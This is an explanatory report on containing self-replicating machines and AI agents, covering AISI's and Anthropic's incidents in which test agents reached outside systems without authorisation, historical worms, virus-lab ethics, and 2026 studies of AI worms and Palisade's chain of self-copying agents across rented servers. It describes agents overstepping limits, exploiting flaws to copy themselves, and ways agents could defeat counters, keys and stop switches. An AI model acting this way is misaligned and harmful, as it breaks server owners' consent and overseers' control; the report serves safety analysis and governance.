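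AISI had walled the agents off from its own internal systems, and they did not break through. It had deliberately given them open internet access so that they could download tools and show what they could do, and it had the developers' misuse filters switched off. The barrier therefore protected the laboratory but not the public, whereas biosafety levels protect both the people in the laboratory and those outside.

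AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Assessing each piece of work is meant to prevent this mistake. A microbiologist who switches from a harmless strain to a dangerous one needs a new risk assessment, even if the equipment is the same.

The other barriers were weak or missing. Nobody had told the agents to use the internet only for the task, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to exceed the intended limits to solve the task, although some agents misbehaved even with proper instructions. The runs weren't fully separate either. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the institute could not treat the 122 runs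 as independent trials.

Monitoring caught the unauthorised activity, but late. The activity began on 25 July, and general security software flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. None of the agents is reported to have copied itself, but one that could would have had up to three days to do so.

AISI can't be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. In October, it reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person had not lowered the rate of attacks in a replay. Making sure the agent knows what is real would therefore not have been a sufficient barrier.

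The institute is now building finer network controls for these tests, and staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. It says containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Like the gene-drive safeguards, the network controls are meant to keep the experiment realistic while removing what would let it spread. The institute could run the same tasks with open and restricted access to a simulated internet to measure whether the controls do this as well as Champer and colleagues' altered drives.

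Like AISI, Anthropic found that tests had reached further than intended. Anthropic (2026) disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the models could have had internet access. That search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic identified the fourth incident, from January, only after reviewing them in August. A biosafety committee would doubt a laboratory's account of its samples if one had been missing for seven months, and Anthropic's delay raises a similar doubt about whether other incidents remain undetected.

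## What limits were proposed for self-replicating robots and digital organisms?

Engineers proposed many limits for hypothetical self-replicating machines, most of which make the machine depend on something only people supply, such as special parts, power or instructions. Few of these limits have been tested in practice, because robots still can't copy themselves without a great deal of help. Such limits have been tested in software, though. In the 1990s, the biologist Thomas Ray bred programs that copied themselves freely but could run only on a computer he had simulated. An AI system can depend on its operator in a similar way while the operator keeps the weights private, but publishing them removes most of that dependence.

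### Von Neumann's machine and NASA's factory

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on how a machine could build a copy of itself. NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982) describes his kinematic machine, which has an arm and a memory tape and sits in a "sea" of spare parts. The machine picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, and either throws it back or joins it to the other parts it needs. When the new body is finished, the machine copies its tape into it and switches it on.

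Von Neumann's tape only has to describe the machine's body. The machine follows the tape once to build a new body, then copies the tape without interpreting it. This answers the old objection that a machine would need a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever.

Von Neumann also sathat supplying a replicator with parts that are already complex could make self-replication trivial. NASA's team gives the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. Engineers use the word "closure" for how fully a replicator can supply its own needs. Closure also matters for safety because people can stop a replicator by withholding whatever it can't make or find.

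The NASA team, which met for about ten weeks in the summer of 1980, wanted the system to be as self-sufficient as possible. It proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, where it would mine the surface and build copies of itself that could do the same. The factory would take about a year to reproduce its own mass. The team preferred the Moon partly because a compact replicator released on Earth might compete with people for living space and energy.

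The factory's instructions could limit the number of copies and generations. Controllers on Earth could also cut the main power with a signal over a special channel. The team expected this to be fairly easy because a factory generates its power in one place, whereas every cell of an organism generates its own. It was less confident about smaller replicators, weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes. It thought a large population of these might become almost impossible to control, and it considered predator machines to hunt them and designs that become infertile when crowded.

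Von Tiesenhausen (1982), in *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems*, proposed a layer of control above the individual factories. This layer would track their number, end growth at the planned capacity and reprogram any factory that had picked up copying errors. Each factory's own control system would normally prioritize keeping the factory working above everything else, which is hard to reconcile with obeying an order to shut down.

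The NASA team also considered selling "mule" factories, which could manufacture goods but lacked some software or process needed to replicate. It predicted a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would restore the missing piece, and doubted that any government or company could hold back the technology for long.

The team then asked how sophisticated a machine would have to be to find and defeat an off switch hidden inside it. It reached no firm conclusion, but thought the machine would need at least four abilities: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing programs and rebuilding itself. That list was reassuring in 1980, but today's AI agents write programs and can often read and edit the files that define them. A copy counter stored in those files would therefore be weak protection, and a power switch the agent can't reach would be much better.

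The idea of a replication counter has still lasted. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* reports that Alex Ellery, a space roboticist at Carleton University, has proposed biologically inspired controls that cap the number of replication cycles. Such a cap has to survive copying errors, because if an error disables the counter in one line of machines, that line keeps replicating after the others have stopped.

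### What robots have managed

The self-stacking cubes of Zykov and colleagues were close to the fuse example by von Neumann's standard, because the robot only had to put ready-made cubes in the right places.

In more recent work from Columbia University, *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built robots from simpler parts, battery-powered bars that lengthen from 28 to 43 centimetres and have magnetic connectors at their ends. By their definition, a robot has a metabolism if it grows using only its own abilities, or with help from robots made of the same components. People may supply energy and material, but the material must be robots or robot parts.

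Six loose bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, moving about two-thirds faster down a slope. In another experiment, a seven-bar robot stood on a raised platform, reached down through a slot and lifted a flat arrangement of bars until they could connect into a new tetrahedron. After the researchers settled on the final set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts.

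That comes close to replication. The new robot had one bar fewer than its helper, though the earlier experiment had shown that a tetrahedron can pick up the missing bar. The paper does not describe a new robot helping to build another.

People supplied the bars, and a human operator also controlled the robots from a keyboard in every physical experiment. The researchers adjusted the slope, the carpet and an obstacle until the folding worked. In 2,000 simulations where the bars moved at random, flat shapes often formed but no tetrahedron did. Wyder and colleagues argue that longer runs would have produced one, so the bars could "grow" even without guidance. Their main evidence is that a person eventually folded one, which proves that the fold is possible but not that random movement would produce it in a reasonable time.

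The supply of bars strictly limits how many of these robots can exist. Each bar costs more than $200 in materials and no bar can make another, so 700 bars can never become more than 100 seven-bar robots. The limit would loosen if such robots became common, because the researchers want them to take parts from other machines. They would then depend on machines whose owners may not have agreed to supply parts.

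### Rules for machines that nobody had built

The best-known fear about artificial replicators was "grey goo", a scenario in which machines far too small to see copy themselves until they wreck the environment. The fear was associated with molecular nanotechnology, whose advocates hoped to build products molecule by molecule. In February 1999, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, held a workshop in California to draft rules before anyone could build such machines.

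The version published in June 2000 includes the rule that "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." It recommends making devices depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" not found in nature, much as biologists have made bacteria depend on artificial amino acids. Alternatively, the instructions could be kept outside the device and broadcast to it. The guidelines also suggest termination dates, audit trails and encrypted blueprints that any copying error would make unreadable. The encryption is meant to prevent evolution, since a mutant that can't read its own blueprint can't replicate. It would also solve the problem of the broken counter, provided the counter was part of the blueprint.

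Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a design in which tiny robotic arms on two surfaces build more arms, doubling their number each round until the surfaces are full. The arms need a supply of ready-made parts, external power and instructions from a computer that coordinates their movements, so an arm that fell on the floor could do nothing. Fast replication can therefore be safe if it can happen only where people supply what the machines need.

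In 2004, Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler went further, arguing in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that manufacturing does not need general-purpose replicators able to extract their own energy (recounted in Jacobstein 2006, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*). Specialised machines fixed in a factory could make small parts, and others could join these into larger ones. A machine removed from the line would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". If that is right, industry would lose very little from a ban on free-living replicators, as with mirror bacteria.

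The argument does not cover people who want to build a dangerous replicator. Jacobstein accepted that a skilled group could, with considerable difficulty, turn a dependent system into one that spreads in nature. He also wanted defensive machines that would work like an immune system, though he acknowledged that an attacker might turn them against themselves. The guidelines cautioned against an outright ban for a similar reason, since a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the remaining 0.01% as the only developers.

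According to *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), from Britain's Royal Society, many participants at a workshop the society held with the Royal Academy of Engineering thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The two academies' final report in 2004 discussed grey goo in an appendix. It said they had heard "no evidence" that such machines would be developed in the foreseeable future, and directed regulators to more pressing concerns, including the safety of nanoparticles in consumer products, as Semiconductor Digest's *Latest UK findings call for caution, regulation, research* reports. That order of priorities was sensible because companies were already selling these nanoparticles.

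The Foresight Guidelines do not appear to have bound anyone. Their drafters hoped that a later version would become the basis for law, with inspections, insurance requirements and penalties. Instead, the 2006 version is mostly scorecards on which professionals, companies and governments rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. Jacobstein acknowledges that openly discussing long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult".

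The Foresight Institute modeled its guidelines on the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA, noting that privately funded laboratories had followed those voluntarily. But NIH could withhold grants, and biologists were already doing the experiments. Foresight had no comparable leverage over researchers, and there were no molecular replicators for a committee to review. By contrast, companies are already running experiments on self-copying AI and could apply a rule to the next one.

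### Tierra and the simulated computer

Ray first planned to have short programs in real machine code compete for space in a computer's memory, which was riskier than the plan he carried out. Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, recounts that Ray intended to use an isolated computer labelled "containment facility", with metal bars over the disk drive and the serial port. Someone could still have carried the programs out, by accident or on purpose, and natural selection would then have favoured those that were hardest to eradicate.

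Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, who studied artificial life at Los Alamos, suggested simulating a computer whose language no real machine could run. This was safer, and it also made the experiment work better, because random changes usually break ordinary machine code and Ray could design a language that tolerated them.

He called the system Tierra and first ran it in January 1990, with a single program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. Shorter versions soon appeared and spread because they took less time to copy. Then a program of only 45 instructions, too short to copy itself, began to multiply by using the copying code of its longer neighbours. Some of those neighbours evolved a way to hide from such parasites, and the parasites evolved a way around it.

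Programs that evolved in Tierra could not run outside it, however well adapted they were. Inside, a "reaper" function removed old and faulty programs once the memory was 80% full. Tierra's parasites show that another kind of limit, leaving out a part that a replicator needs, is a poor safeguard if the replicator can use its neighbours' copy of that part.

In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) proposed extending Tierra across thousands of computers on the internet, using their spare processor time. He argued that this would be safe because the organisms would be only data to any real machine, and the software that carried them between computers would not evolve. He compared this arrangement to email, which carries messages written by people who are "completely out of control" without causing trouble on the network.

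Computer owners would have to install the Network Tierra software before digital organisms could run on their machines. Ray explains in *Network Tierra FAQ* that if an organism tried to move to an address outside the participating machines, the system would substitute the closest matching address among them. He also planned hard limits on how much each organism could send. Sun Microsystems hired an outside security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the project. Anyone who turned an evolved program into a product would probably have to remove its ability to reproduce. Early tests, in 1996 and January 1997, involved about 140 computers and lasted a few days each.

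These were thorough precautions for an academic project, which, unlike a worm, required the owners' consent. The comparison with email is the weak point. The internet worm of 1988 had spread partly through a flaw in a widely used mail program, so harmless data can become running code if the software that handles it is faulty. Ray's argument therefore depended on the carrying software being sound, which an outside reviewer like Shimomura was well placed to check.

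Ray wrote his first replicator by hand, but replicators can also arise without anyone writing one. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled simulated environments with random programs, none of which could copy itself, and let them interact and rewrite one another. Self-copying programs tended to appear, even without random mutations or any reward for copying. None appeared in one very simple programming language that allowed self-copying, so the result depends on the environment. Reviewing what researchers intend to create could miss such a replicator, but running the programs on a simulated computer would still contain it.

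### What an AI system could depend on

Ray's barrier is hard to reproduce for AI agents. Researchers can run an agent on a simulated computer, but the agent is useful because it can work with the commands and programming languages of real computers. If it escaped, it could use those skills on most machines, whereas a Tierran program would be gibberish on any machine other than its simulated one. The line between data and instructions is also less clear for agents. A language model can act on the text it reads, so a message from one agent to another may work as an instruction even if the software that carried it has no flaws.

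Broadcast instructions are a closer match, because an agent that relies on a company's hosted model can't act until the company answers its queries. The company can strengthen this dependence by issuing access keys that expire after an hour and work only from approved machines. An expiring key acts as a termination date that the copy can't edit. The company can also encrypt the stored weights and release the decryption key only to its own servers, so that a stolen file is useless by itself. An agent could get around the limits on access keys by stealing another customer's key, much as the Tierran parasites used their neighbours' code.

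Once anyone can download a model's weights, the model no longer depends on its developer. The developer could train it to refuse to copy itself, or to work only with a password, but a user with the weights can retrain it, which would be the AI version of a bootstrap kit. The model still needs chips and electricity, but many people supply those. Publishing the weights therefore removes the option of operator dependence for that model, and the developer can't restore it later because the downloaded copies can't be recalled.

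If an agent loses access to a closed model, how much open weights help it depends on how good the substitute is. Suppose the agent's reproduction number is 1.2 when it uses a company's model. If the best open-weight model it can find a machine for succeeds only half as often, the number falls to 0.6 and the copies die out. That protection will last only until good enough open-weight models fit on the machines an agent can reach. No such model fit on the imitation household devices in Anthropic's tests.

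Phoenix and Drexler's argument applies partly to AI. A company that wants a thousand agents can have a central program start them on a fixed list of machines, with a fixed budget, without giving any agent permission to start another. The company would lose little, and a faulty agent could do less damage. But a robotic arm can't build anything once it has left the factory, whereas an agent that leaves such a system keeps its skills and needs only another computer to run on. The design also doesn't affect what other people do with an open-weight model.

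For an AI system, the equivalent of the Foresight Guidelines' "natural, uncontrolled environment" is the ordinary internet, with its rentable servers, badly secured devices and freely available models. A developer following the rule would have to test a model in a realistic imitation of the internet before publishing the weights, because it could not afterwards make the model depend on something the internet lacks.

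## What rules did computer security draw from worms?

The main rule computer security drew from worms is that a self-spreading program may run only on machines whose owners have agreed to it. The field learned much of this from two accidents, one in a company laboratory and the other on the early internet. The consent rule suits AI agents well, but rules about blame are harder to apply to them because those rules assume that somebody wrote the program and meant it to spread.

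### The worm at Xerox

In the late 1970s, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center began writing worms to do useful work on computers that would otherwise sit idle overnight. The center had more than 100 suitable machines on one network. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a program made of segments, each running on a different machine. When one segment disappeared, the others found an idle computer and copied the program onto it. They couldn't take over a busy computer, and even an idle one had to accept a request to restart. The researchers also left out the code for writing to a local disk, so there was little risk to any disk a colleague had left in the drive.

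One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test. By morning dozens of machines had crashed, and whenever somebody restarted one, the worm took it over and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy had been corrupted as it moved between machines. They couldn't tell which computers were still running the worm, and some were behind locked doors. But they had built in an emergency stop because of an "ill-formed but very real concern". A separate program sent a special message over the network and every running segment of the worm stopped, leaving 100 dead machines around the building.

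A worm could also grow too large without any corruption if a fault cut the network in two. If the fault separated the machines of a two-machine worm, the segment on each machine would lose contact with the other and start a replacement, leaving two worms once the network was reconnected. Each segment would have worked correctly given what it could detect. The researchers therefore wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down any worm that grew past a set limit. Later worms ran without trouble for weeks, and one ran for more than a month.

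### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet on 2 November 1988. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor network security was. He tried to limit the worm's growth by having it check whether a machine already held a copy. But he worried that defenders would fake a copy's presence, so he had the worm copy itself one time in seven even when the check found one.

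Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check each machine. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, the computer scientist Spafford reports that a machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempted infections in one night. On a machine that already had the worm, 225 checks would have added about 32 copies. Infected computers slowed down under the load, and many crashed.

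The Morris worm, unlike the Xerox worm, had no emergency stop. When Morris saw how fast it was spreading, he and a friend at Harvard sent anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was so congested that the message took more than a day to get through. Many sites had also disconnected themselves to keep the worm out, which blocked the repairs too. A stop signal is therefore much more useful if it has a channel that the replicator can't clog.

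Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. Press accounts put the number at about 6,000. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traces this figure to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Applying that share to the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet gives 6,000, but other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000 and the cost between $100,000 and $10 million. Spafford gives a range of 3,000 to 6,000 machines.

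The count is poor partly because no organisation was responsible for making one. The US Defense Department's research agency soon funded an emergency response team to coordinate such work, though at first only for the agency's own networks. Overseers need some idea of how many copies of a replicator exist to tell whether its reproduction number is above or below 1.

### Why good intentions were no defence

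A jury convicted Morris in 1990 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against breaking into computers. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. At the time, the law punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss of at least $1,000. On appeal, Morris argued that the government should have had to prove he intended the loss as well as the access.

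The Second Circuit disagreed. The 1984 version of the law had stated the required state of mind twice, once for the access and once for the damage. When Congress rewrote the provision in 1986, it kept the requirement only for the access. The judges concluded that a person who deliberately enters somebody else's computer is responsible for the loss that follows, intended or not. Kerr, writing in the *NYU Law Review*, cites a 1996 ruling in which another appeals court also refused to require intent to cause damage.

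Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorized access, since he held accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court answered that the worm was designed to reach computers where he had no account. Permission to use one machine on a network did not extend to the others.

Morris's intent is unclear. Spafford notes that the worm contained no code meant to destroy anything, but also that it hid itself and had no way to stop spreading, so its wide release was probably deliberate. Cornell's inquiry called Morris's conduct unethical. Spafford later judged that it was probably right to spare Morris prison, and that the conviction had deterred few people, if any.

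### Handling live viruses

A virus, unlike a worm, attaches itself to another program and spreads when somebody runs that program. Spafford counted about one new virus a month in 1988, and by 2003 companies were receiving reports of more than ten new pieces of malicious software a day. Antivirus researchers needed samples to study, but a live sample can still replicate, and anyone who receives one can release it.

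Researchers therefore tried to restrict who could get malware samples. People outside trusted sample-sharing channels were traditionally advised to use a substitute, according to *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* from AMTSO, a body that sets standards for testing security products. The usual substitute is the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus programs detect as if it were a virus. Customers can use it to check that their protection is switched on without handling anything that spreads.

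Professional codes set similar rules. *Rules And Guidelines*, the code of AVAR, an association of Asian antivirus researchers, tells members not to create, release or exchange viruses "unless it is strictly for the purpose of research and analysis". The exception depends on how strictly people apply it, since a careless virus writer can also claim to be doing research. The *VTC Code of Conduct* (2001), from the University of Hamburg's Virus Test Center, covered students as well as staff and aimed to prevent side effects on people and equipment outside the laboratory.

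These customs had little legal force, but researchers who ignored them could lose the trust of the colleagues who supplied their samples. In 2003, the industry found that a university was harder to discipline this way.

### The Calgary course

In May 2003, the University of Calgary announced a course in which students would write viruses and worms. John Aycock, who designed it, argued that professionals who could write a virus would be better at stopping one. The trade journal Virus Bulletin, in *School without thought* (2003), called this "barking up the very wrong tree". Graham Cluley of the antivirus company Sophos told Times Higher Education that there were already 80,000 viruses and that the world did not need more breaking out of universities.

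eWeek's *Virus Writing Course Stirs Controversy* quotes a more precise objection from two associated groups of antivirus professionals. They said students could instead take apart existing viruses or write safe programs that demonstrated a method of infection "without building in the reproductive sequences". The University of Calgary went ahead with the course even though, according to *Univ. of Calgary Defends Decision to Offer Virus-Writing Course* (2003), some companies said they would not hire the graduates.

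Computer security researchers put a lot of work into containment. *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (Aycock and Barker, 2004) describes a locked brick room with cameras and no connection to any outside network. Nobody could carry a phone or a disk past a line of bright tape on the floor. The machines ran different kinds of software, so a program that escaped its simulated computer would have trouble spreading to the laboratory's server. Every self-spreading program also needed a built-in mechanism to stop it working outside the laboratory or after December 2003.

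Aycock and Barker thought technical barriers alone would fail, because a student could do the work somewhere else. They spent about a fifth of the course on law and ethics before letting anyone into the room. Students signed a contract drawn up by the university's lawyers. They worked in pairs, and both partners had to enter their passwords to start a session on a machine. The instructor followed the same rules in front of the students, including leaving his phone at the line.

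The laboratory protocol began as an adaptation of Canada's biosafety guidelines, and independent security consultants and antivirus researchers reviewed the arrangements. The original plan let students bring disks in as long as they did not take them out again, but the university dropped that permission after reviewers objected.

The plan for an escape was much weaker. It covered only the investigation afterwards, and Aycock and Barker admitted they could not be sure of reaching the right people at antivirus companies in time. They also had no measure of how well contracts, ethics teaching and pairing students worked. The course had no reported security problems, but one term with a small class is a limited test.

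The University of Calgary had a good answer to the fear that a virus written in its course might escape, but not to the objection that students did not need to write one. For self-copying AI, the critics' alternative would be to test each step of replication separately, as *RepliBench* does. This is often safer, but it doesn't show whether an agent can combine the steps. A laboratory that needs to find that out has a better reason to build a complete replicator than a course that could teach the same skills without one.

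The hostility did not last. Some security companies welcomed Calgary's introduction of a course on writing spam and spyware, according to EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course*. They may have been more receptive partly because neither spam nor spyware has to copy itself.

### Worms that were meant to help

Some programmers proposed worms that would do good, for example by removing other worms. In the 1990s Bontchev, then at the Hamburg center, asked members of an online forum about viruses why they disliked the idea, and he collected their objections in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*

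The most obvious objection to "good" viruses was the lack of consent, since changing other people's data without permission is generally unethical and often illegal. Critics also objected to the lack of control. The author of a released virus can't predict which machines it will reach, and some may not have existed when the author tested it. If an ordinary program has a fault, its author can issue a corrected version, but the author of a virus would first have to find all the copies. Defenders would also have to distinguish good viruses from bad ones, so even a harmless virus could take defenders as much time as an attack.

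Bontchev's strongest objection is that a program that does not replicate can nearly always do the same job. He considered a virus proposed by Fred Cohen, who had formally defined the computer virus, that would delete temporary files across a network. It would enter only machines where the administrator had placed an invitation file. This addressed consent in principle, but nothing proved that the file or the virus was genuine. Ordinary scheduled programs were also already deleting temporary files.

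The worm Welchia tested these objections in August 2003. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as Blaster, a destructive worm then spreading widely. It deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's repair for the flaw and restarted the machine. Its author had set it to remove itself in 2004. But Welchia searched for new machines so aggressively that its traffic overloaded networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems, and in September it hit the system that the US State Department used to check visa applicants.

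All of Bontchev's main objections applied to Welchia. Nobody had agreed to the repairs or the restarts, and the worm's author had no way to correct it once the congestion began, months before its expiry date. Administrators could not be sure what Welchia had done, so they had to remove it like any other worm. Microsoft was already offering the same repair to anyone who wanted it.

The best argument for something like Welchia is that many owners had not installed the patch, and their infected machines were harming other people. Bontchev's example of an acceptable replicator suggests a better remedy. A company can set up its antivirus software to copy itself to any computer that tries to join the company network. The user may refuse, but then the computer can't connect. The company protects its own network by controlling access to it, without altering anyone's machine against their will.

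For replicators on the wider internet, Bontchev proposed that a program should install itself only after receiving an invitation cryptographically signed by the machine's owner. The program would have to prove its identity in return, and it would do nothing without a valid invitation. He admits that most people would not call such a program a virus. The security company ESET later proposed using the same kind of list to check government plans to use malicious software. The list would work equally well for checking any plan to send out AI agents to hunt down other agents.

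### What the law punishes now

Congress has rewritten the provision used against Morris. The most serious version of the offence is now knowingly transmitting code and intentionally causing damage without authorisation. A person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation can still be guilty if they cause damage recklessly, or even without intent or recklessness, though the latter is usually a misdemeanour. Morris's defence would therefore probably still fail. The law covers almost any computer connected to the internet.

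The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, opened for signature in 2001, also covers tools. Article 6 requires members to criminalise making, selling or distributing programs designed or adapted primarily for offences such as illegal access, if the person intends them to be used that way. Members may opt out of much of this. A general-purpose AI model would rarely meet that description, even if it could copy itself, because most people use it for other things. Software that directs a model to break into one machine after another might well meet it.

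Both laws leave room for research. US computer fraud law does not punish people for writing a worm and running it on their own machines, because this involves no unauthorised access or damage. Article 6 does not impose liability where the purpose is not to commit an offence, such as in the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. In 2022, the US Justice Department also told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but the department can change this policy, and researchers can still face private lawsuits.

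Lawful research can still harm people. The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapted the ethics of medical research to computing. It asks researchers to respect people, weigh benefits against harms, distribute both fairly, and respect the law and the public interest. It also notes that computer experiments can affect people who never deal with the researchers, such as the owners of infected machines.

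Conferences have made such principles conditions for publication. USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference, requires authors to discuss the ethics of their work, including who could be affected and how they dealt with possible harms. Reviewers can reject a paper on ethical grounds. This gives academics a strong reason to think about harm early. But reviewers see the paper only after the experiment is over, and a company that doesn't want to publish there can ignore the rules.

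### Consent, changing code and blame

The requirement for consent applies to AI with little change. The owner of a hijacked server has the same objection whether a fixed script or an AI model chose it. Researchers who test self-copying agents should use only machines whose owners have agreed, and make sure the agents can't reach any others. Bontchev's invitation would be a technical way to apply this rule, provided that a person holds the signing key. An agent that could sign invitations, or persuade another agent to sign them, could authorize its own copying without the owner's consent.

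For AI agents, the rule needs to require prior consent from the person responsible for the agent as well as from the machine's owner, with a limit on the number of copies. If only the owner's consent were required, an agent could rent servers with its operator's money and install a copy on each, because the cloud company would have agreed to every rental.

Safeguards that assume fixed code are less dependable for agents that adapt. A digital signature can show that a program or a set of model weights is the one its maker released. But a copy with properly signed weights could still behave quite differently from the approved agent, because its instructions and memory may have changed. Calgary's expiry dates, like a replication counter, are weak protection if the agent can edit them. The Xerox stop message worked because every running segment still acted on it. The worm watcher is a better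 precedent for adapting agents, as long as the watcher can cut off machines or network access without the agents' cooperation.

The rules about blame are the hardest to apply to AI agents. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a website running, and the agent decides to install a copy of itself on a stranger's server. Morris lost because he intended the access, whether or not he intended the damage. The company may have intended neither. According to the Senate report that the Second Circuit relied on, the 1986 law was not meant for "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, which could describe the company's conduct. Prosecutors can't charge the agent, because it is not a legal person. They would have a better case against the company if it had seen the agent do this before and then run it again with the same permissions.

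The server's owner might still sue the company for negligence. Courts often consider what careful people in the same field normally do, so the customs that developed around viruses could matter. A company that had ignored well-known precautions, such as restricting network access and keeping a separate means of stopping the agent, would be easier to hold liable than one that had followed them. However, some courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, and the owner would first have to find out whose agent it was.

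Several organisations may have contributed to the copying. One may have trained the model, another written the software that let it run commands, and a third given it access to the internet. It usually makes sense to start with whoever decided what the agent could reach, because that party could have prevented the copying most easily. A developer should share the blame if it knew that its model tended to copy itself and did not warn customers. With an open-weight model, the operator may be the only party able to stop the agent, but if the operator is anonymous, the victim may have nobody to sue.

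## How did two research groups handle self-spreading AI in 2026?

In the spring of 2026, two groups showed AI agents spreading from machine to machine, but they made nearly opposite choices about safety and publication. A team led from the University of Toronto took advice from university offices and the Canadian government, contained its worm with barriers the worm had no access to, and kept the code private. Palisade Research, a US group that studies dangerous AI abilities, mentions no outside review in its paper. It let an agent copy itself across rented computers in four countries and published its code and prompts.

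Toronto's containment was clearly better than Palisade's. The publication decisions are harder to compare, because the Toronto team had written special software that made a weak model much more capable, while Palisade mostly used software that anyone could already download.

### The Toronto worm

Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by patching the flaws they use. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested whether an open-weight model small enough to run on a single chip could drive a worm that works out a new attack for each machine. They built a simulated company network of 33 machines and planted at least one known flaw or careless setting in each. In each of 15 runs, they started one copy of the worm and left it alone for seven days.

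On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took full control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy on 20.4. The longest line of copies reached seven generations. The worm took about five days to reach half the network because each machine required hundreds of queries to the model.

The paper also reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, which Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026) repeated as "nearly three-quarters". But 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by 31.3 gives 73.8%, so that figure is probably the share of identified flaws that the worm used. Copies of the worm ran on 61.8% of the machines.

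Even that figure comes from conditions that favoured the worm. Every machine had a flaw and could reach every other machine, and no security software or staff protected them. A single attempt to take over a machine worked only 44% of the time, but the worm made up for this because different copies kept trying. On a defended network, each failed attempt would have given defenders another chance to notice the worm.

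Three of the machines had flaws that became public only in April or May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The researchers supplied published information about these flaws, and the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Defenders therefore can't assume that an older model will be unable to exploit new flaws.

The 15 main runs did not test Guan and colleagues' claim that the worm has no single point whose removal would stop it. The team had only 30 chips for 15 networks, so it ran the model on shared servers outside the networks, and every copy's queries travelled back through the machine where the worm had started. Switching off that machine would have cut every copy off from the model. In a separate test, the agent started with the administrator's password and had to install both the model and a copy of itself on machines with suitable chips. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.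 The worm can therefore sometimes carry its own model, but it did not do so during the week-long spread. Anthropic's experiment with imitation household devices had a similar limitation.

### Palisade's chain of copies

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports more than 1,000 runs in which an agent had to break into a machine and get an AI model running on it. The improvement in Anthropic's Claude Opus models attracted the most attention. Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 81%.

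The Claude models installed an open-weight model from the Qwen family rather than copies of themselves, because customers have no access to Claude's weights. The 81% therefore measures how well Claude can break into a simple target and install another developer's model. It also excludes runs in which the model refused. With those included, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 40 runs.

The Qwen models copied themselves. The most successful, with 27 billion weights, produced a working copy in 16 of 59 runs, which was a third of the runs in which it did not refuse. Across the whole project, the models refused in 517 of the 1,153 runs that the paper lists. Their refusals were inconsistent and could disappear when the researchers described the task differently.

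Palisade also ran a chain of copies across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The 27-billion-weight model started on the first machine and copied itself to the other three in turn, exploiting a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with nobody intervening. The paper reports only one chain, which proves that this can happen but not how often it would.

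Each copy in the chain had only one next target, so the reproduction number could not exceed 1. The population could have grown only if copies found more targets, and the researchers did not test whether they could. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the right chips.

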